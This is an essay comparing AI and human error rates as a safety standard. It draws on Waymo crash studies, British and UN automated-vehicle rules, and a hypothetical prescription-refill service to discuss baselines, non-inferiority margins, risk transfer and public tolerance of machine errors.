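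Pharmacy error rates have a similar spread. For *National observational study of prescription dispensing accuracy and safety in 50 pharmacies*, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) sent observers to inspect filled prescriptions in American pharmacies. They found errors in 77 of 4,481 prescriptions (1.7%) and judged five of the errors clinically important (0.11% of prescriptions). The 1.7% rate is well below the 4.9% in the English study, but the studies counted different things. The American observers checked whether the pharmacy had correctly filled the doctor's order, while the English reviewers also checked whether the doctor should have ordered it. That second check is closer to the job of the invented service, which decides whether a refill should go ahead.

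Both studies found rates of serious error far above the 0.005% in the invented example. Definitions of "severe" vary, so a real service could have a rate that low. If a service reported such a rate, the first thing to check would be whether the figure came from incident reports.

The service also has to measure errors the same way for people and software. If it takes the pharmacists' rate from incident reports and the software's from a full record review, software exactly as good as the pharmacists could look far worse. In the hospital study, record review found almost 90 times as many harms as voluntary reports did. A mismatch can also favor the software, for example if the supplier tests it on tidy cases and the buyer compares the result with a thorough audit of its own staff. The cleanest design is to draw one sample of ordinary requests, get decisions from both the pharmacists and the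 software, and have the same judges grade them blind.

### Driverless cars: the best-documented comparison

Few organisations have published that kind of comparison on a large scale. The best-documented one concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. The researchers couldn't test Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same cases, so they had to make comparable two sets of crash records that were collected for different purposes under different rules.

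Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is about 841 fewer injury crashes, including 55 fewer serious ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was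 68% lower.

| | Waymo's own figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Period | to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Difference in injury crashes | 82% lower | 81% lower |

Although the percentages in the last row are nearly identical, Waymo's crash rates are two and a half times the IIHS's for both human drivers and self-driving cars. Some of this difference is due to the different periods and cities studied, but much of it comes from how each study handled unreported crashes.

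### The crashes that people don't report

Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report those either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

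Waymo raises the human crash count to correct for under-reporting. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which increases the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit each city. It doesn't correct the counts of serious injury crashes or crashes that set off an airbag, where under-reporting is probably smaller. It still finds 82% fewer airbag crashes than for human drivers, so its result doesn't depend on the correction.

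Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the machine count. They read the description of every driverless-car crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They kept the "maybe" cases, which raised Waymo's crash count.

This filter matters enormously. The study's counts and mileage give the following rates for Waymo under three different rules:

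| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police would "definitely" or "maybe" hear of it | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police would "definitely" hear of it | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The same cars on the same roads can therefore look nearly twice as dangerous as people or eight times as safe. The top row is unfair because it compares all crashes, however minor, on one side with only police-reported crashes on the other. But the choice between the other two rows depends on human judgement, and the judges knew the cars were driverless. A check against the records gives some reassurance, since the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

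The unit of counting can also distort the comparison. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so if an analyst counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars, the human rate comes out at little more than half of what it should be. Both studies avoid this by counting vehicles for both groups.

### Matching the roads

A fair baseline also has to come from similar driving. Both studies leave out motorways, which Waymo's driverless service hardly used in the periods they cover, and both use human drivers from the same cities. The city matters because Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it serves in San Francisco and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. A driverless car with a rate of 3 would be far safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

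Waymo goes further and weights the human rate by the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates*, a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, likewise aligned its human benchmarks by vehicle type, road type and location. Teoh and colleagues used averages for whole urban areas and put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of that gap. Most of the rest presumably arises because robotaxis drive mostly on dense city streets, where people crash more. If so, Waymo's figure is fairer, but it depends more on modelling that raises the human rate and so favours Waymo.

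Some differences between Waymo and human driving remain in both studies. Neither could adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to explain this. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so some of the fall in injuries comes from having fewer people on board. The airbag figures don't have this problem, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

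If staff at a prescription service send the difficult requests to a pharmacist and only the simple ones to the software, the software will have a low failure rate for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Austin, and what two crashes can show

Austin was the only city where the IIHS study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48, a difference of 3%. Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in a little over half a million miles. At the human rate, the expected number over that distance is 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

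The standard calculation for small counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The Austin figures are therefore too uncertain to establish whether Waymo was worse than human drivers there or as good. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The same problem is worse for deaths. The IIHS study included no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes on their own.

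### Who supplied the data

The IIHS study is largely independent of Waymo. Its researchers filtered the crashes and built the human baseline themselves. But they got the number of driverless miles from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. Waymo also wrote the descriptions of its crashes, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions in the database.

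Waymo's 64 crashes would equal the human rate only if it had driven fewer than 16 million miles, rather than the 50 million it claimed. An error that large is hard to believe when regulators and insurers study the company's figures closely, so the conclusion looks safe. There are no mileage figures to check for other companies. Cruise, a competitor that stopped its driverless service in 2023, had 41 crashes that passed the same filter, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without its mileage.

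When an office or clinic buys an AI system, the supplier is likely to know how many cases the system has handled, and the buyer is not. The buyer should therefore log its own cases from the first day.

### Which human?

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. That is the right comparison for judging whether a city's roads become safer when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. But it's a fairly low standard, and many people would expect a machine to exceed it.

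In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles. They proposed three possible standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

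Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard, and some thought all three options were too low. The commissions didn't choose one and recommended that the government set the standard, which seems right for a decision about how much risk the public should bear.

The three standards can be applied to prescriptions. The average pharmacist, bad days included, is the one in the table, with 10 severe failures a year across the service. A careful and competent pharmacist is rested, has the full record open and follows the guidelines. A pharmacist who is never at fault makes a wrong decision only when someone else has supplied wrong information, such as an allergy that a doctor recorded incorrectly. This last standard is close to requiring zero errors, which no realistic test could establish.

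The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to measure because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo therefore can't calculate one for the kind of driver it models when testing how its cars avoid collisions, who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes building a reference driver from large amounts of real driving data instead. Another option is to compare with people in newer cars, which crash less. This made little difference in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

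A pharmacy has an easier job because it could measure the careful standard directly. It could give a sample of requests to rested pharmacists with plenty of time and the complete record, and count their failures. The gap between their failure rate and the everyday rate would show how much the service could gain by improving working conditions instead of buying software.

The best performers are hard to use as a standard for rare failures because they are hard to identify. Suppose the invented service has 20 equally good pharmacists who each handle 10,000 requests a year and average one severe failure every two years. In a given year, about 12 of them would have no severe failures by chance alone. If a manager called those 12 the best and required the software to match their record, the standard would reflect luck rather than skill. The best performers can still be a useful standard for common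 failures, where there are enough errors to tell skill from chance, or if the manager picks them in one year and measures them in the next.

The comparator should also include the checks that people already work with. Suppose the service's pharmacists make 25 severe errors a year and colleagues catch 15 before they reach a patient, leaving the 10 in the table. Software that replaced both the pharmacists and the colleagues who check them, and made 20 severe errors a year, would beat the individual pharmacists but double the number of severe errors reaching patients. For a deployer deciding whether to replace a whole process, the existing team with its checks is the minimum comparison. This is easy to get wrong because studies tend to test professionals one at a time.

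### Why Britain chose "careful and competent"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2026 the Department for Transport consulted on a draft statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one.

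The department argues that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It also found that nobody could define a higher one, and respondents who described a better-than-careful driver mostly listed the same behaviours as for a careful one. A stricter British rule would add to what the UN requires, and the department expects this would delay self-driving vehicles and their safety benefits.

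The public seems mildly in favour of the standard. People in workshops commissioned by the department gave it moderate support, which grew once they understood that the standard was above average. They also found the phrase ambiguous. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The industry body ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft. The government does not appear to have published a final version yet.

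Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one, mainly because it couldn't be checked before a vehicle is authorised. Showing that a vehicle meets a crash target takes an enormous amount of driving, and Britain has no self-driving vehicles in use at scale. Collisions that happen after authorisation come too late to inform the decision. The department adds that a fair benchmark would have to vary by type of road, and that some police forces have had problems recording crashes reliably.

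So the draft instead describes behaviour in ten principles, which include predicting hazards, obeying traffic law and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The department believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a vehicle could make excellent driving decisions throughout its tests and still have a rare fault that kills someone every few million miles, which an examiner would be very unlikely to see.

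The objections to a numerical target are good reasons not to make one a condition of authorisation in 2026, but they don't rule out using one later. The government must report every year on how well the vehicles perform, and a published target would make those reports much harder to fudge. The objections are weaker still for a prescription service that handles 200,000 requests a year and records every one. It can measure its common failures within months, so it has little excuse for relying on the phrase "careful and competent" instead of a number.

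### The UN's version

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, with support from China, the EU, Japan, Britain, the United States and others, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

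The draft text quoted in the British consultation calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping used the same phrase. The regulation calls it a "general concept", and manufacturers have considerable freedom to interpret it. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply it. They can compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, with none presumed better. They must also build a safety case.

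This flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers everything from motorway lorries to robotaxis, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard by comparing their systems with different imaginary drivers. The human baseline should at least fit the place where the vehicle will operate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that the EU's rules tie the baseline to the conditions a system is designed for, while the UN's lane-keeping regulation did not. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, wants the baseline to use recent accident data for the area and service concerned, and the limit to be stricter than current human performance there. It says that judging automated valet parking against decades-old national averages, for example, could make safety worse.

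### How close is close enough

After choosing which human the AI should match, the deployer has to decide what counts as a match. No test measures a failure rate exactly, so the criterion has to allow for chance variation in the results.

Two common rules for comparing the software with the pharmacists come from clinical trials. A superiority test checks whether the software is better. It passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference, its failure rate minus theirs, is below zero. A non-inferiority test allows the software to be slightly worse. The service decides beforehand on a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate it would accept, and the software passes if the whole interval is below that margin.

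Suppose the invented service runs a trial in which the pharmacists decide 200,000 requests and the software decides another 200,000 similar ones, with no effect on patients. Each side happens to make exactly the number of failures in the original table. If failures are rare and independent, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

(s − p) ± 1.96 × √(s + p)

Here s is the number of failures by the software and p the number by the pharmacists.

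| Severity class | Pharmacists | Software | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,800 | 1,000 | −800 | −904 to −696 |
| Moderate | 190 | 160 | −30 | −67 to +7 |
| Severe | 10 | 40 | +30 | +16 to +44 |

The software is clearly superior on minor failures. On moderate ones it did better in the trial, but the interval includes zero, so it fails the superiority test. If the service had set a margin of 20 extra moderate failures a year, the software would pass the non-inferiority test, because the interval's upper limit is 7. On severe failures it is clearly worse. It could pass the non-inferiority test only with a margin above 44, which would mean accepting more than five times as many severe failures as now.

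Each severity class needs its own margin. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is a tenth of an overall failure rate of 1.0%, but applied to severe failures, it would allow 200 more a year on top of the current 10.

The harm weights can be used to set the margins. With weights of 1 for minor failures, 20 for moderate and 1,000 for severe, the 800 minor failures that the software avoids are worth 800 points, enough to offset 40 extra moderate failures. A margin of 20 extra moderate failures would therefore still leave patients better off across those two classes. The 800 points wouldn't offset a single severe failure, and even the 1,400 points that the software saves on minor and moderate failures together would offset only one. But a service may have too few cases to test a margin that small. Showing that the software causes at most one extra severe failure a year would take about 77 years of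 requests on each side, even if the two rates came out identical.

A finding of "no significant difference" between people and software is not an adequate substitute for a non-inferiority result, because it may only mean that the test was small. The two crashes in Austin, for example, showed no significant difference, but they were also compatible with a crash rate nearly four times the human rate. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because a small sample gives a confidence interval too wide to pass.

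Whether the software should have to outperform humans depends on what the people at risk gain from it. Patients might reasonably accept a few more moderate failures if they get their medicine the same day instead of waiting a week, but it's hard to see why they should accept any more if the only gain is lower staff costs. Britain's Act can be read as requiring vehicles both to at least match careful drivers and to make the roads safer than they are now.

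Non-inferiority has another weakness when software is updated. If each new version is allowed up to 20 more moderate failures a year than the last, five updates could add 100 a year without any version failing its test. The service should compare every version with the original pharmacists. It should also carefully measure those pharmacists' failure rate before the switch, because afterwards there may be no pharmacists still making these decisions.

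## Is "as good as a human" a sound criterion?

Even carefully measuring the pharmacists' record doesn't settle whether it is the right standard for software. The best-known answer for cars came in 2017 from an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry, which said authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission added that risks which technology can't remove may be acceptable in a vehicle that meets this test. It called the standard "a positive balance of risks", and engineers now call it positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the German car industry in particular has used it as its guide to acceptable safety ever since.

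### What waiting costs

If people would otherwise do the work, keeping a safer system switched off harms those it would have protected. The hypothetical second product from earlier had 5 severe failures a year where the pharmacists had 10. A service that waited two years for something better would accept 10 severe failures it could have avoided. Nobody would blame the delay, because the failures would look like ordinary pharmacy errors.

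Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated such losses for self-driving cars in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They modelled 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars improved, how quickly people bought them and how safe ordinary cars became. In one scenario, Americans could buy self-driving cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90% safer by 2035, made up 80% of travel after 40 years and had saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect. The cars then reached 80% of travel in only 30 years, but had saved just 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined, and in the near term in most of them.

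These results assume that regulators know how safe the cars are on the day of release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that a real developer has only an estimate with wide error bars. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Even if that figure were exact, a fleet whose true death rate was 10% lower would have to drive about 25 billion miles for an even chance of showing the improvement with 95% confidence. That is about 92 times the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by the end of June 2026.

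Koopman and Wagner would still allow release on an expectation of safety, provided the developer has tested as much as is practicable, followed sound engineering practice and committed to learning from near misses before crashes happen. They call this positive trust balance. The approach is reasonable, but the public must rely on the developer's good conduct where there is too little data to demonstrate safety.

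Kalra says the right threshold for releasing self-driving cars is "somewhere in between" slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. Kalra doesn't recommend releasing them as soon as they beat the average driver, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says that this did not influence the research.

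Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, also argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that holding machines to a higher standard than humans causes deaths by slowing the adoption of safer technology. When a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, several Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions. Nobody was hurt, but the incident made the local news and a city supervisor called for a hearing. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths made no comparable news. Waymo's record so far makes the argument hard to dismiss. But it depends on a large, measured advantage, and it gives much less support to a system that its developer merely believes to be slightly better than people.

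### The human standard may be too low

The pharmacists currently have 10 severe failures a year, but nobody chose that number as acceptable. A machine might do far better, and the public may expect it to. Koopman and Widen cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that only a hundredfold improvement would be broadly acceptable.

Defenders of the human standard are right that, when the only alternative is a worse system, rejecting a slightly better one doesn't help patients. But the service may have other choices. Suppose a cheap new alert would let the pharmacists cut their severe failures from 10 a year to 4. Software with 5 a year would be better than today's pharmacists, but the service should buy the alert instead. Likewise, a supplier who could halve the software's failures at little cost can't excuse leaving them in by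 pointing out that pharmacists do no better. So a poor human record is a bad reason to stop improving a system, though comparison with that record can still show that a system is too dangerous to release.

### An average can hide who gets hurt

Many medicines leave the body through the kidneys, so a dose that is safe for most people can build up in someone with kidney disease. Suppose kidney patients make 4,000 of the hypothetical service's 200,000 yearly requests, and 30 of the software's 40 severe failures affect them.

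| Patients | Requests | Severe failures by the software | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 4,000 | 30 | 0.75% |
| Everyone else | 196,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| All | 200,000 | 40 | 0.02% |

For everyone else, the software is about as safe as the pharmacists, whose severe failure rate is also 0.005%. For kidney patients, it is 150 times as dangerous as the pharmacists, assuming the pharmacists' failures are spread evenly across all patients. A kidney patient who sends a request every month would have roughly a 1 in 12 chance of a severe failure within a year.

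This software fails the overall comparison, but a better version could pass it and keep the same flaw. If the supplier reduced severe failures to 8 a year, all among kidney patients, the software would have fewer than the pharmacists' 10. But the severe failure rate for kidney patients would still be 0.2%, 40 times the pharmacists' rate.

Koopman and Widen (2024) call this risk transfer in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and expect that many people would reject it. They also cite a European Commission ethics report that recommends against raising the risk for any category of road user, even if total harm falls. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) similarly responds to the claim that overall benefits outweigh any risks, saying that fewer deaths in cars may not justify more deaths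 among cyclists.

However, a rule that no group may ever end up worse off would be too strict. Almost any change is worse for somebody, and an analyst who divides patients finely enough will always find a group with bad results, sometimes by chance alone. The service can avoid most of this problem by listing the groups before testing, based on medical factors such as kidney disease, pregnancy and age, and setting a limit for each. Kidney patients have an especially good claim to a limit because they gain little when other people's refills arrive on time, and nobody has asked them to accept a much larger risk to improve the average.

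The service can also often avoid the trade-off. It could send the 4,000 kidney requests to pharmacists and give the software the rest. If the other failures fall evenly on all requests, this mixed service would make about 1,016 minor failures a year, 161 moderate ones and 10 severe ones. With weights of 1, 20 and 1,000, its total harm would be about 14,400 points, compared with 15,600 for the pharmacists alone and 44,200 for the software alone. Because the service would have chosen to separate kidney patients after seeing the failures, it should confirm the result on new requests.

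### Every copy makes the same mistake

Twenty copies of a program make the same mistakes at the same time, whereas twenty pharmacists seldom all misread the same drug in the same week. Suppose the pharmacists make 10 severe failures every year, while the program makes none for nine years and then 100 in one week after a faulty update. Both average 10 a year over the decade, but the local hospital could cope with the pharmacists' failures much more easily, and the program's first nine years would have given no warning of the faulty update.

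Koopman and Widen warn that a bad software update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network could disable or confuse hundreds of cars at once. In the San Francisco blackout, a mild example, Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could proceed. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. Stopping was cautious for each car, but a cluster of stopped cars can block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had earlier reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, although nobody definitively showed that any had injured someone.

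Correlated failures also make test results less informative. If the software's 40 severe failures happen independently, the 95% margin of error on that count is about 12 in either direction. If they come in clusters of ten, the margin is about 39, because there were only four separate events. A service that used the formula for independent failures would be far too confident in its comparison with the pharmacists.

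Like copies of an AI system, pharmacists who rely on the same sources share mistakes. An engineer can repair every copy at once, while a manager has to retrain pharmacists one by one, but this advantage depends on someone noticing the fault early. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that a new update can also undo a positive risk balance that the previous version had achieved. A comparison of averages therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how many patients one fault could harm before someone stops it.

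### Failures that a person would have avoided

Some machine errors look bizarre to people. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a jointed bus. Its software tracked only the front half of the bus, so the car drove into the back half. Another robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then pulled over with the person trapped underneath.

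It may not matter that a competent driver would have avoided these mistakes if machines avoid a larger number that people make through drink or fatigue. Similarly, a stroke harms a patient just as much when a familiar kind of error caused it. But strange errors are more worrying for practical reasons. Existing safeguards target human errors, so a patient may notice the wrong box of tablets but not an error of a kind that no pharmacist has ever made. The service can account for this by counting the failures that reach patients after all the usual checks. An obviously avoidable error may also indicate others that nobody has found yet.

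The law is stricter. Negligence means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken, and courts judge each case on its own facts. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want negligent driving by computers to be extremely rare, whatever the overall death rate. American regulators have also tended to act on particular dangerous behaviours. For example, Tesla had to recall cars it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and the regulator has not traditionally weighed a vehicle's total record in such decisions.

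For the prescription software, the equivalent might be approving a drug when the patient's record lists a severe allergy to it. The service should require the supplier to fix any such error promptly, even if the software beats the pharmacists overall. If the error can't be fixed, the service should use the severity weights to decide whether to use the software. An absolute ban on software that makes such errors could keep a much safer system out of use because of one rare mistake, and patients would then suffer more of the pharmacists' errors.

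Suppliers can also misuse the idea of fault to lower their failure counts. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that they are rear-ended twice as often as human drivers. The law might blame the following driver every time, but the robotaxis would still be causing more crashes. Koopman and Widen would require a fleet to do better than human drivers on both the crashes it causes and its total crashes. Likewise, if the prescription software approves a dangerous refill because a doctor's record was out of date, the service should count the failure, because a pharmacist might have phoned the doctor to check.

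### Someone has to answer for the harm

A patient harmed by a pharmacist knows whom to complain about. If software makes the decision, the supplier can blame the pharmacy for using it wrongly, and the pharmacy can blame the supplier. Both may also blame the nearest employee. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for an employee in this position, after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside.

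The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found not only that the test driver wasn't paying attention, but also that the company's safety culture had serious problems. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal. Uber's self-driving unit settled with the victim's survivors and faced no criminal charge.

This objection concerns the law more than the failure rate, and lawmakers can fix it. Koopman and Widen propose holding a computer driver to the same standard of care as a human one, and making the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. A pharmacy could settle much of the question of who is liable in its contract with the supplier. Clear liability would probably also reduce failures, because a company that pays for them has a reason to prevent them. Without clear liability, an injured patient has nobody to claim against,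 however low the failure rate, so the service should treat accountability as a separate condition of release.

### When there is no human baseline, or it moves

Some systems do things that people have never done. Sepsis Watch, for example, predicts sepsis (an extreme and often fatal reaction to infection) a median of five hours before doctors could see the signs. Doctors don't make this prediction that early, so there is no human error rate to match. A hospital can still compare the number of deaths with and without the system.

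In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use invented numbers to show that an AI system can make twice as many errors as doctors and still do less harm. In their example, doctors assess 100 patients and make 10 errors, five of which are missed cases of sepsis. An AI system assesses the same patients earlier and makes 20 errors, ten of which are missed cases. All the patients with missed sepsis die, but ten more of the doctors' patients die because they were correctly diagnosed too late. This makes 15 deaths with the doctors and 10 with the AI. The example favours the AI by assuming that early treatment saves everyone who gets it. Mainz and colleagues conclude that a hospital may sometimes accept lower accuracy from AI than from people. But a hospital that compared harm instead of accuracy would not need a lower standard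 for the AI in this example, because fewer patients die with it.

If no earlier process exists, the deployer has to weigh the harm against the benefit directly or set a fixed limit. This is the case for software that offers preventive drugs to healthy people whom no clinic would have contacted.

Even a good baseline can become outdated as people get better tools, and a supplier can take credit for improvements that don't come from its AI. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes each car more dangerous, but the lives saved by the braking hide the added risk. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with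 it off. A fair test of the prescription software would therefore give the pharmacists the same interaction alerts as the software.

The baseline can also get worse. Some Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) worried that radiologists would lose skill if AI selected which images they discussed. One woman expected the opposite, because somebody has to stay expert enough to develop the AI. If the worried women are right, software could look better every year only because the people it is compared with were getting worse. The service can raise the standard when pharmacists with new tools do better, but it shouldn't lower it when they fall out of practice.

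### The alternative may not be a person doing the job

The argument that delaying deployment leads to avoidable deaths assumes that people would otherwise do the same work. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen give a case where they wouldn't. Mass transit is far safer than driving, so robotaxis that merely matched human drivers could increase deaths by drawing passengers from buses and trains. Transit might then lose so much fare revenue that it had to cut services, pushing still more people into cars.

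The alternative to AI can also be worse than the human baseline suggests. Mainz and colleagues compare AI with the best human who is "reasonably available", since even the best doctor needs time off. If there aren't enough radiologists, a scan may wait for weeks, and the harm from that delay should count against the human alternative. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) ask in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* whether a slightly less accurate system might be worth having in an understaffed department. It might well be if scans would otherwise not be read in time.

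Lower cost is a more difficult justification. Mainz and colleagues argue that a hospital can spend what it saves on other patients and so produce more health overall, but they accept that this has limits. Many philosophers would object to a small increase in the risk of undetected stomach cancer that paid for slightly better recovery from broken ankles, however many ankle patients benefited. The argument is safer when the savings are spent on preventing harm at least as serious as the harm the AI adds. Under the invented service's weights, replacing the pharmacists completely adds 28,600 points of harm a year, so the savings would have to prevent the equivalent of about 29 severe failures elsewhere each year. A manager who relies on this argument should be able to say what the savings are being spent on.

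The best alternative may also include the AI. Viberg Johansson and colleagues interviewed their participants during a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, in which AI read each mammogram in addition to the usual two radiologists to test whether it could replace one of them. One radiologist and the AI together detected more cancers than the two radiologists, and would have recalled fewer women for further tests. An AI system that outperformed radiologists working without it might still be a poor replacement for a radiologist who uses it.

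### What people say they would accept

Lenskjold and colleagues became interested in error rates after a Copenhagen hospital began using AI to diagnose osteoarthritis in knee X-rays and it misclassified the first patient. At a staff meeting in February 2022, they asked radiologists, radiographers and office staff what error rate would be acceptable for humans doing this task, and then what rate would be acceptable for AI. The average answers from the 44 respondents were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

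In an earlier validation, the AI had an error rate of 13%, compared with 10–14% for human readers. The AI therefore far exceeded the staff's limit for machines, as did every human reader. The survey was small and informal, and the researchers excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the average acceptable error rate to about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans, so the gap would be smaller but would remain.

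A much larger German study, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), did not find the same pattern. It surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people. All of them answered questions about credit scoring by algorithm, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to consider either algorithms or human experts judging job applicants, the risk of reoffending and healthy behaviour. Respondents expected algorithms to be wrong about 20–30% of the time but were willing to accept only 5–7%. Across the three tasks, they did not consistently hold algorithms to a stricter standard than experts.

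Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger respondents accepted about four more from algorithms. Those who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let an algorithm pass an unsuitable job applicant, an error that might benefit them.

The two surveys' results may differ partly because the researchers posed the questions differently. Each Danish participant answered for humans first and AI immediately after, which invites a contrast, while each German participant considered only one of them in the later scenarios. The German survey is better evidence about the general public, but its tasks were mostly predictions about people's behaviour, and the Danish staff were judging a system they worked with.

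The 16 women in the Swedish interviews were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI system that did. Most expected people to make mistakes but thought healthcare technology shouldn't. Two added that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas AI errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. Many would still accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists. The women generally trusted the health service, so less trusting patients might answer differently.

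### Is the stricter demand a bias?

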